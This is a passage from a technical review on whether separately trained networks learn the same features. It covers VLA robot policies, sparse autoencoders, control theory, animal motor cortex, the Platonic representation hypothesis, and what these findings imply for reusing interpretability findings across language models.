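Häon and colleagues found neurons related to movement in both OpenVLA and π0-FAST, two models that output action tokens. They chose the neurons separately in each model by the words the neurons promote, such as "fast" or "up". Both backbones learned these words before robot training, so finding such neurons in both models is unsurprising and less informative than finding that the neurons affected movement.

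In OpenVLA, the "fast" and "slow" neurons changed the size of the robot's movements. The effect of the "up" neurons depended on their depth in the network. The average upward displacement was 0.007 when the researchers activated only those in early layers, 0.086 for late layers and 0.098 for all layers.

Researchers tested π0-FAST on a physical UR5 arm after fine-tuning it on demonstrations at different speeds and heights. The "slow" and "low" neurons changed the robot's movement in the expected direction, but the "fast" and "high" neurons made little difference. They suggest that the model may already have treated its normal movement as fast and high.

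The two models thus have some neurons with similar labels and effects, but the study did not test whether the neurons respond to the same situations. Häon and colleagues warn that a neuron associated with "up" in one model or task may behave differently in another.

### Memorised features

Some features are unlikely to recur because they are specific to certain recordings. Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA and classified the features as general or memorised. A general feature responds to a recognisable event in many episodes, such as the gripper closing on an object, and often switches on and off several times. A memorised feature is tied to one episode, scene or narrow version of a task, and tends to stay on once active.

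A classifier trained on a hand-labelled sample of features labelled the rest as memorised or general, using statistics such as the share of episodes in which a feature is active. The large majority of features were memorised. Fine-tuning on small datasets made memorisation more common, while larger and more varied datasets such as DROID led to more general features.

This limits how much two VLAs trained on different demonstrations could have in common. But memorised features might recur in models trained on the same demonstrations, as many VLAs fine-tuned on LIBERO are. These matches would show that the models had memorised the same recordings, not that manipulation requires those features. Researchers should therefore report matches among general features separately from matches among memorised ones.

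Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, used a similar classification on three VLAs fine-tuned for LIBERO. These are the shares of active features that they classified as memorised:

| Model | Features of the current observation | Features of the action |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 67.4% | 52.3% |
| π0.5 | 64.1% | 44.4% |
| X-VLA | 99.4% | 36.5% |

π0.5 and X-VLA had almost the same success rate on these tasks (96.6% and 95.8%), so equal performance did not require a similar mix of features. The training data may matter as much as the architecture. On RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, 95.5% of π0.5's observation features were memorised, compared with 64.1% on LIBERO. The percentages are approximate, since they come from a classifier trained on 222 hand-labelled features for LIBERO and 96 for RoboTwin.

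Each feature counts equally in these percentages, regardless of its importance. Swann and colleagues found that changing general features one at a time altered the robot's behaviour in the expected way across different tasks and scenes. A small number of general features could therefore account for much of what two VLAs share.

### Retraining the SAE or the policy

Researchers sometimes retrain an SAE with different random seeds on the activations of a single policy. Jin and colleagues report that their SAEs were about equally accurate across seeds, and that the robot's success with the reconstructed activations was also stable. Grant and colleagues trained SAEs with three seeds on π0.5. Each time, reconstructing tokens separately worked better than averaging them, with mean success rates of 80.0% versus 20.0% at one layer and 86.7% versus 6.7% at another.

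These checks test how reliable the SAEs are. They use the same policy in every run, so they can't show whether retraining the policy would produce the same features. Two SAEs can also be equally accurate without finding the same features. For example, if activations vary equally in two directions, any pair of perpendicular axes reconstructs them perfectly.

To test universality, researchers could fine-tune VLAs from different backbones on the same demonstrations, using several seeds per backbone, and then train several SAEs with different seeds on each resulting policy. They would give all the policies the same recorded episodes and match features by when they activate. If, for example, 70% of features had a close match between two SAEs trained on the same policy, and 65% did between SAEs trained on different policies, the policies would be almost as similar as the method could detect. Matching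 features between the original backbones in the same way would show how much of that similarity existed before robot training.

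## Whether physical constraints make control policies converge

All robots obey the same mechanics, which suggests a general argument that their policies should learn the same features:

1. Good control requires certain state variables, such as the body's speed and tilt.
2. Physics determines which variables these are.
3. Training finds compact codes for them.
4. Separately trained policies therefore share features, and do so more than language models, because no small set of equations governs text.

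Some results fit this argument, such as the large weights on the hips and waist in the G1 humanoid's policies for all three motions. But each premise holds for only some kinds of feature.

### Does good control require a model?

Several theorems support the first premise. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment, without retraining, then its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causes and effects among the variables that determine its success. Their method finds the mixtures of changes at which the agent's best decision switches, then uses these switching points to infer the underlying probabilities.

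The proof covers only decisions that leave the environment unchanged, such as labelling an image. But a robot's torques move its body and change what it senses next. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a related theorem for agents whose actions do affect the environment.

Their agents can pursue many goals, each with up to n steps. The method offers an agent two incompatible goals, such as making an action succeed at most k times in a series of attempts, or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice shows how likely it "expects" success to be. The error in the recovered probability has a limit:

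|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, P̂ is the estimate, and δ is the largest share of the achievable success rate that the agent loses on any goal. If P is 0.5, n is 51 and the agent is optimal, the estimate is within 0.1 of P.

A walking policy hardly fits this description, because it pursues a narrow range of goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no model if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. They recovered the model from the agent's choices, not its activations, so two agents could both contain a model in this sense but represent it in unrelated ways.

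Most robots also lack complete information about their surroundings. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extended the approach to this case by asking what an agent must remember. For example, a quadruped without cameras might have the same joint readings on firm ground and on ice. If its memory is also the same, it has to act the same way in both places, even if the best action differs.

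Nayebi measured the cost of such confusion using bets on what the agent will observe next. Suppose the agent's memory merges two histories for which the correct bets are opposite. If such conflicts arise in a fraction q of cases, and the probability of the predicted event differs from one half by at least γ in each, the agent loses on average at least this share of its achievable success:

2qγ / (1 + 2γ)

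With q = 0.3 and γ = 0.25, the loss is at least 10%. But an agent need not remember a distinction that its tasks never test.

Nayebi also proved a form of universality. If two agents keep only the distinctions that their common tasks require, and their losses approach zero, their memories are the same up to a one-to-one relabelling. But this relabelling can take any form, so a variable that lies along a straight line in one agent's activations may not do so in the other's.

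### Control by feedback

An old objection to the first premise is that an agent can keep checking the world instead of modelling it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, as Richens and colleagues recount.

A simple joint controller applies a torque equal to a constant k times the gap between the target angle and the actual angle, so a push away from the target produces a torque back towards it. The controller doesn't need to estimate the push or the robot's mass.

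Its accuracy is limited, though. If the joint has to support a constant load of 5 newton-metres and k is 100 newton-metres per radian, the joint settles 0.05 radians (about three degrees) from its target. Engineers can remove this error by adding a second torque that builds up for as long as the error remains. This torque stops changing when the error reaches zero, at which point it equals 5 newton-metres, so the controller contains an estimate of the load even though nobody designed it to have one.

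Whether a control policy needs an internal estimate depends partly on how much error the task allows. The memoryless ANYmal policy worked with only its current sensor readings, but the Wukong-IV policies followed commands more accurately when they had to estimate their speed.

According to Richens and colleagues, the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that certain optimal controllers act deterministically. People sometimes cite it as proof that every good controller must model what it controls, but the supposed model could even be a rule that chooses the same action in every state.

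### Redundant movements and codes

Physics determines what information is sufficient to predict a robot's motion under known forces. For a rigid quadruped with twelve joints, this is the position and orientation of the trunk, the joint angles, and the rates at which all of these change, 36 numbers in total. But a network can store the same information in different forms, for example by representing speed directly or as stride length and stride frequency.

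Physics also leaves a choice of movements. A hand's pose has six dimensions, three for position and three for orientation, so an arm with seven joints has one to spare. The hand's velocity depends on the joint speeds through the equation

ẋ = J(q)q̇

The matrix J has six rows and seven columns, so some nonzero combination of joint speeds always leaves the hand still. People can feel this by keeping a hand flat on a table and moving the elbow. The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein raised the general problem of how the human nervous system chooses among the many ways to perform the same action.

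A flat arm with three one-metre links can reach a point two metres away with its links at 60°, 0° and −60° to the horizontal, or at 60°, −60° and 0°. It can also move continuously from one posture to the other while its hand stays at that point. Policies that settle on different postures may both need to represent how far the hand is from the target, but there is much less reason to expect them to share a feature for the angle of the middle link.

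An energy penalty could lead both policies to the same posture, but the match would then depend on the reward as well as on physics. Similarly, a single reward for walking can lead to several gaits.

### Other solutions that training does not find

Networks may also reach the same solution because training favours it over many others. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) tested this in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* on three tasks: adding up whichever of two signals a cue selects, remembering the latest pulse on each of three channels, and remembering an angle during a delay.

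They first trained 40 ordinary recurrent networks per task, with ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. On every task, these networks learned the same kind of solution, built around fixed points. On the first two tasks, a linear map could predict one network's activity from another's almost perfectly.

Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks with a penalty for resembling an ordinary one:

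loss = task error + λ × similarity

The similarity term measured how well a linear map could predict the ordinary network's activity from the new network's. It left out the part of the activity that directly produces the output, because any two networks that perform the task well must share that part.

The penalised networks solved the tasks with oscillations instead. One network stored the angle in a code that kept rotating during the delay. On the adding task, a linear readout could no longer reliably identify which signal the cue had selected, although a nonlinear readout could.

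These tasks therefore had several solutions, but ordinary training kept producing the same one. A researcher who compared only the 40 ordinary networks might have concluded that the tasks required fixed points.

The alternatives were usually somewhat less accurate under the training conditions, so the tasks may have favoured the usual solution to some extent. But one penalised network did better than the ordinary ones when the angle was noisy and the delay was long. None of the tasks involved a body, and a body's mechanics might rule out some of the alternatives.

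Even if training favours compact codes, "compact" can mean different things. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) analysed a linear network that receives one number and has to output it after a delay τ. They compared two ways for the network to be efficient:

- **Small weights:** the network stores the number along one direction and holds it there.
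- **Low activity:** the network passes the number through a chain of directions and amplifies it shortly before the output.

In a network of N neurons, the chain's total activity is roughly proportional to τ/N, so a larger network can perform the task with less activity. However, the networks with the lowest activity were also the most sensitive to noise. The penalties and noise used during training might therefore determine which code a policy learns, even for the same robot and task.

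In the low-activity networks, the most active directions were not the ones that most influenced the output. CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, so in such networks it could miss the features that matter most for control.

Agreement can also vary within a network. In Yamaguti and Nakamura's rhythm-switching networks, the groups of neurons for the two fastest rhythms overlapped to varying degrees, but the group for theta, one of the slower rhythms, stayed largely separate across training runs.

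### Evidence from animals

Recordings from animals can test whether separate nervous systems learn similar dynamics for similar movements. In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) recorded from the motor cortex of three monkeys as they moved a handle to one of eight targets. They reduced each recording to its ten main patterns of activity, then used canonical correlation analysis to find the linear maps that made pairs of recordings most correlated.

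After this alignment, activity was almost as similar between monkeys as between two sets of trials from the same monkey. A decoder trained on one monkey also predicted another's hand movements nearly as well as a decoder trained on that other monkey. Agreement was weaker among four mice pulling a joystick, whose movements varied more. *Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats* (2022) also reports decoding behaviour across animals, in a less constrained setting.

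Similar arm movements produce similar sensory feedback, which could explain some of the agreement. But the monkeys' neural activity was about as similar before they moved, while they were planning, as it was during the movement.

The results don't isolate the effect of physics, because monkeys of one species have similar brains as well as similar bodies. Safaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to this common brain organisation. They also trained artificial networks to make the same reaches, and penalised some of them for having similar dynamics. The penalised networks moved almost identically to the others but had much less similar dynamics, so similar behaviour did not guarantee similar activity.

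The closest robot equivalent to the monkeys is a set of policies with the same body and network design but different random seeds. The monkey results therefore give little reason to expect the same agreement between a humanoid's policy and a quadruped's.

### Harder tasks may leave fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2024) proposed that as a task becomes harder, fewer networks of a given size can solve it, so those that do should be more alike. They call this the contravariance principle. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of it for networks with no redundant neurons.

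The proof works backwards from the output. A ReLU neuron's output is zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line, which creates a kink. A one-to-one linear map between two networks cannot remove a kink. If the networks agree after a layer, their kinks must therefore occur for the same inputs, so their neurons must match one to one, apart from scaling. The same argument then applies to the layer before. It can fail for some choices of weights, but these are vanishingly rare.

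Applying this to robots is difficult. The proof assumes that one network's outputs are already a linear transformation of the other's, which may not be true of two policies with different gaits. Yamins and Nayebi also leave open whether trained networks have so little redundancy.

A related theorem allows some redundancy but requires the networks to match linearly at two neighbouring layers. It guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of the neurons in the earlier layer match, where d is the number of neurons in that layer and m is the minimum number that must be nonlinear for the task. If walking required 30 nonlinear neurons in a layer of 128, the theorem would guarantee matches for only about 23% of the layer's neurons.

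Experiments support the principle for some kinds of similarity. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks. They made the tasks harder mainly by adding independent channels, for example by making some networks remember pulses on more channels than others.

On harder tasks, the networks' dynamics were more similar, as measured by dynamical similarity analysis, but their weights were less similar, even after the researchers matched the neurons. The geometry of the activations, measured separately, did not follow the same pattern as the dynamics. Harder control tasks might likewise make policies' dynamics more alike without making their neurons or geometry easier to match.

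*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* separates the effect of a shared world from the effect of the tasks. Its world is the locations of 5,075 real cities. Transformers learned to answer questions about the cities, such as the distance between two of them, without being given their coordinates.

A linear probe could usually recover the coordinates from the activations of networks trained on one question type, but the geometry of these activations varied considerably between question types and even between seeds. When networks learned two or three question types, average CKA rose to about 0.85 in several layers, even between networks that had no question type in common. The networks trained on one question type in this comparison were also accurate, so poor performance doesn't explain why their activations were less similar.

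If control policies behave like the networks in the city-name experiment, the same physics may make the same variables decodable from each policy without giving those variables the same geometry. Training each policy to walk, turn and climb might make the geometries more similar. But the experiment used one network design and the same city names throughout, so it didn't test anything equivalent to changing a robot's body.

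Tasks that share a representation can also differ in how much further training on them helps with other tasks. After a network had learned all seven types of question, teaching it about 100 invented cities through questions about angles helped it answer other questions about them, but teaching it through questions about distances did not.

### One body compared with all of language

The contravariance principle weakens the claim that policies should share more features than language models. A language model has to predict text about arithmetic, geography, law and many other subjects, and developers often train different models on overlapping text. A walking policy may train with one body and one reward, on data it generates itself. If the number of distinct demands matters most, language models should share more features with each other than single-task policies do, with general-purpose robot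 models in between.

Physics may still make control policies agree strongly on a few variables. A walking policy has to account for the body's tilt at nearly every step, whereas a language model doesn't use its knowledge of maritime law for most sentences. Policies could therefore share their most important variables more reliably than language models share rare features, even if policies agree less overall. No study seems to have compared the two kinds of network on the same measure.

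### Where the argument works

The argument is most convincing for information that control regularly requires, and weaker for how a network stores it:

| Kind of feature | Where the argument may fail | Likely pattern across policies |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk speed or tilt, when the task depends on it | Physics does not determine the code | Usually decodable, but in different forms |
| Load, friction or ground slope | Feedback may be enough | Present when ignoring it is costly |
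| Arm swing or the posture of a spare joint | Several movements work | Shared mainly by policies that move alike |
| A memory held at a fixed point or in an oscillation | Training may choose between them | Common under one training method, less so under others |
| The role of an individual neuron | The network may have neurons to spare | Often no exact match |

Agreement between seeds cannot show whether physics or training produced a feature, because both explanations predict it. Four experiments could help separate them:

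- **Penalise similarity.** Researchers could train a second walking policy with a penalty for resembling the first, after excluding information that both copy from their sensors. If the task requires the shared features, the robot should walk worse as the similarity falls. The penalty should measure how well the new policy's activity predicts the old policy's, because a network can lower its CKA score simply by adding irrelevant activity.
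- **Change the training method.** Features that the task requires should survive a change of learning algorithm, weight penalty or initial weights on the same robot. Features that depend on a bias of training may not.
- **Change the physical demands.** Researchers could train one set of quadrupeds with a constant load and another with a load that varies between walks. If good control requires an estimate of the load, the second set should develop one whichever algorithm trains them, and removing it should make them walk worse.
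- **Add tasks.** Policies that learn to walk, turn and climb should agree more across seeds than policies that only walk forwards. Researchers would need to compare them on the same forward walks.

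## What the robot evidence implies for language models

Researchers who study language models rely on universality when they reuse findings from one model on another. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes an ambitious version, a "periodic table" of circuits that researchers could consult whenever they interpret a new model. More modest versions reuse a probe, a feature's label, or a steering vector, which is a direction added to a model's activations to change its output.

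Other methods don't require models to be alike, because researchers apply them from scratch to each model. They can train a new probe on the model they want to monitor, label its features automatically, or test its behaviour without looking inside. Gurnee and colleagues, like Chughtai and colleagues, favour automated methods if circuits turn out to differ completely between models.

### Neurons and features that recur

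Individual neurons rarely recur in language models trained from different seeds. Gurnee and colleagues compared five such GPT-2 models. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). They subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, and called a neuron universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5. Only about 1.3% of the neurons in the medium model (1,253 of 98,304) and 4% in the small one passed.

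The universal neurons usually responded to something clearly identifiable, such as a particular letter or medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that over 80% of such neurons stayed universal at later stages of training, and that removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features recur more often. In *Towards Universality*, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a transformer, and on a Mamba model of similar size. For each Pythia feature, they found the most strongly correlated feature in the other model, then repeated the search with fewer differences between the two sides:

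| What differed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Seed of the SAE only | 0.806 |
| Seed of the language model and SAE | 0.725 |
| Architecture, and therefore both seeds | 0.681 |

A random SAE scored below 0.2. Retraining the SAE on the same model accounts for about 60% of the gap between 0.681 and a perfect score of 1, while changing the architecture adds only 0.044, so the choice of SAE mattered more than the choice of model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found an even larger effect in Llama 3 8B, where two SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features.

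Wang and colleagues also found similar induction circuits in both architectures. These circuits continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier. But Mamba often stores information about a token one position later than a transformer does, so a researcher who knew the transformer circuit would know what to look for in Mamba but not exactly where.

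### Rotating features from one model to another

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* tested whether an SAE trained on one of nine Pythia-70m seeds could reconstruct the activations of the others. The average explained variance, which has the same scale as R², ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers. With a rotation fitted on a single batch of text, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the individual features match. In a smaller model from the same study, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. The rotation may therefore have aligned mainly the directions of greatest variation. The study also compared when each feature was active in two Pythia models, and rotation raised the average correlation from close to zero to only 0.25 to 0.44.

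Another result is hard to reconcile with the rotation account. Even without rotation, at least 99% of the SAE features in intermediate layers had a counterpart in another seed with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best match was above 0.9. Yet the fitted rotations looked completely random, and the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.16. The cosines may be high because the SAEs started from the same initial directions and stayed close to them, in which case they are weak evidence about the language models.

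The study's author recommends rotating steering vectors before moving them between models, but in a summary post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, he lists the expected improvement as a prediction. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested a similar idea in November 2026. For each word, they calculated the direction in a hidden layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word:

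v = Jᵀu

Here u is the vector the model uses to score the word at its output, and J is the average effect of small changes in the hidden layer on the final layer.

The arrangement of these directions was similar across 23 language models from five families. CKA between models from different families averaged 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.64 for the output vectors alone and 0.002 when the words were shuffled. When Murphy and Brostow gave the intermediate layers random weights but kept the trained output vectors, CKA was still 0.57, so training those layers accounts for only part of the agreement.

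They then fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. A transferred direction should change the probabilities of related words in the same pattern as the receiving model's own direction does. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.72 in late layers, which is 92% of the 0.78 reached by the best unrestricted linear map. This is stronger evidence of a shared causal role than reconstruction is, because it comes from an intervention.

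Removing single features is a stricter test, and Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied it to image encoders. Li trained several SAEs on the same layer, matched their features by direction, and removed each feature and its match in separate runs. If δ is the change in the encoder's output from removing the first feature and δ′ the change from removing its match, the error is

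ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. 12% of pairs passed in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller SAE. None of the 4,608 deliberately mismatched pairs passed.

Each comparison used the same encoder and changed only the SAE's seed. Transferring a removal between separately trained models will probably be harder. None of the published studies described here includes an equivalent of Li's test for separately trained language models.

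### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis is a broader claim, because it also covers networks that learn from different kinds of data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared 78 image models and found that those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another. It also compared language models with image models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, it measured what share of the ten nearest neighbours was the same in both models. Better language models shared more neighbours with image models, but the highest overlap was only 0.16 out of 1.

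Huh and colleagues explain why such agreement could arise with an idealised example. Suppose a network learns to distinguish events that occur close together from events paired at random. Under certain conditions, the similarity of its representations of events a and b becomes

f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

If two events each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.05, they occur together five times as often as they would if they were independent, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1.6. This value is the same whether the network is given pictures or words, provided that each event corresponds to exactly one picture and one description.

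Real captions leave out much of what a picture contains. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the reported agreement between image and language models was also coarse. With 1,024 candidates, a picture's ten nearest neighbours can include pictures that are only loosely related to it. When the number of candidates rose to 15 million, the overlap between one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62. The same caution applies to the nearest-neighbour comparison of world models by Li, Ma and colleagues.

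The overlap between text and images stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of candidates instead of the nearest ten. The models therefore agreed about broad categories but not about finer distinctions. Agreement with image models also levelled off among recent language models ranked by reasoning benchmarks, although the original trend partly continued when they were ranked by two tests of language prediction and common sense.

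Other critics question the measure or the hypothesis itself. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Koepke et al., 2026) corrected measures such as CKA for network size and found that most of the evidence for global convergence disappeared, while agreement between neighbours remained. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the supposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events, is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

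Universality among language models does not depend on this dispute. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed picture captions and compared how the models arranged the captions within each category. These arrangements correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even between models from different families. Language models can therefore have very similar geometry without sharing it with image models.

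### A grid-world agent and its instructions

*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026) compares language models with an agent that learned to act. Milano and Nolfi trained ten networks to imitate a demonstrator in BabyAI, a simulated grid world. The agent saw nearby squares, received an instruction such as "go to the red ball", and chose among six actions. The part of the network that processed instructions had no earlier language training.

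The researchers compared the agent's representations of 108 instructions with those of language models, using the overlap of the 15 nearest neighbours (precision@15). They report that the agent scored 0.70 to 0.73 against three language models and BLIP, a model trained on captioned images. The language models scored 0.83 to 0.93 with one another, and random vectors scored 0.13.

Much of this agreement could come from the wording. The instructions combine six verb phrases, three objects and six colours, so each colour appears in 18 of them. Suppose two models both grouped the instructions by colour but ordered each group at random. Each instruction would have 17 neighbours in its group, and the expected overlap among the nearest k would be k/17. This is how that compares with the detailed results for the three language models:

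| Neighbours compared | Agent and language models | Grouping by colour alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.88 |

Sharing a single word could therefore produce higher scores than the study found. The scores also grow almost in proportion to k, which suggests that the models agree on a broad group of neighbours but hardly on their order.

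Milano and Nolfi used random vectors and shuffled instructions as controls, but neither preserves the words that different instructions share. An untrained copy of the agent's instruction network would preserve them. They could also replace each instruction with an arbitrary code, so that the codes for "red ball" and "red key" had nothing in common. If the agent still arranged the goals as language models do, that structure would have to come from learning to act.

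The comparison also covers only the instructions, not the agent's representations of its position, the objects around it or its next action, which are closer to the features researchers look for in robot policies.

### What divergence or convergence would imply

If a careful study found that separately trained robot policies had few features in common, this would be weak evidence against universality in language models, because we might expect the policies to diverge whether or not language models share features. For example, if the policies had an 80% chance of diverging when language models share features and a 90% chance when they don't, finding that they diverge would lower a 50% belief in universality in language models to 47%.

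There are several reasons to expect policies to diverge more:

- **Data.** The GPT-2 models learned from the same text, as did the Pythia and Mamba models, whereas policies trained by reinforcement learning generate their own data.
- **Objective.** Language models learn to predict the next token in a given text, which leaves less open than a reward for forward speed.
- **Range of tasks.** Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in systems that perform well on many tasks, and they note that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence as vision and language.
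- **Scale.** They also expect larger networks to converge more, and many walking policies have only a few hundred neurons.

Internal differences between robot policies would count more heavily against a general law that equal performance requires equal internals. Two ANYmal policies both walked, but one had three fixed points and the other had seven, which is already a counterexample for that kind of structure. This result is compatible with the narrower claim that large models trained on similar text share features.

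If robot policies converge on the same features, the implications for language models depend on the cause. Policies might share a feature for body tilt because gravity makes tilt important. That would tell us little about language models, because text has no direct equivalent of such physical constraints. The result would be more relevant if the policies shared the feature because gradient-based training favours simple solutions, since language models are trained that way too.

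Vision-language-action models resemble language models more closely but provide less independent evidence. Grant and colleagues' experiment with filler instructions fits the weak form of universality, but the shared information could come from the backbones' earlier training on text and images.

The comparison also depends on what the models output. Murphy and Brostow could compare directions for thousands of words because all their language models produce words. When they used image classifiers that had never seen text, the transferred directions had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. Image encoders without a trained output for categories did not align at all on this measure, even though their activations did. A quadruped policy with twelve joint commands has only twelve output directions, too few to fit a rotation on some and test it on the rest.

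### What each use requires

Each use of universality needs a different kind of similarity:

| Use | What the models must share | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new probe for each model | Nothing | Not needed |
| Reusing a list of variables to look for | The same information | Many features have close counterparts |
| Moving a probe or steering vector | The same geometry, up to a map that researchers can fit | Good for word directions, after a rotation |
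| Moving a feature's label | Features that respond to the same inputs | Partial, with average best correlations of about 0.7 |
| Moving the removal of a feature | Features with the same effect on the output | Not yet tested in this way |
| Moving an explanation of a circuit | The same computation | Some examples, such as induction |

The weak form of universality is enough to reuse a list of variables from one network in another. Applying an explanation of a circuit to another network requires the strong form, at least for that circuit. Intermediate uses require more than shared information, but not identical neurons or weights.

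Testing the methods behind these uses takes less compute with robot policies than with language models. Researchers have trained hundreds of policies for one humanoid, while the language-model studies above used five or nine seeds. A feature that appears in all five seeds could still be missing from up to 45% of training runs, at the 95% confidence level. If it appears in all of 100 seeds, that upper limit falls to 3%.

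A simulator also records the robot's true speed, tilt and contact forces, so researchers can check a feature's label directly. This matters because, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues, correlation-based measures cannot settle which of several related things a network represents. Researchers can vary speed and stride frequency separately in a simulator, but it is hard to vary one property of a sentence while keeping everything else fixed.

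Researchers could then fit a rotation between two walking policies on one set of situations and use it to transfer a speed probe, a steering vector and the removal of a feature from one policy to the other. Testing all three in new situations, across hundreds of pairs, would show how often good geometric agreement predicts the same effect on walking. Li found that comparing what two features add at the edited layer predicted the result of removing them in about 99% of pairs, but only within a single encoder. If this check, which takes less compute, also worked between separately trained policies, researchers would have a reason to try it on the few language models with several public seeds.
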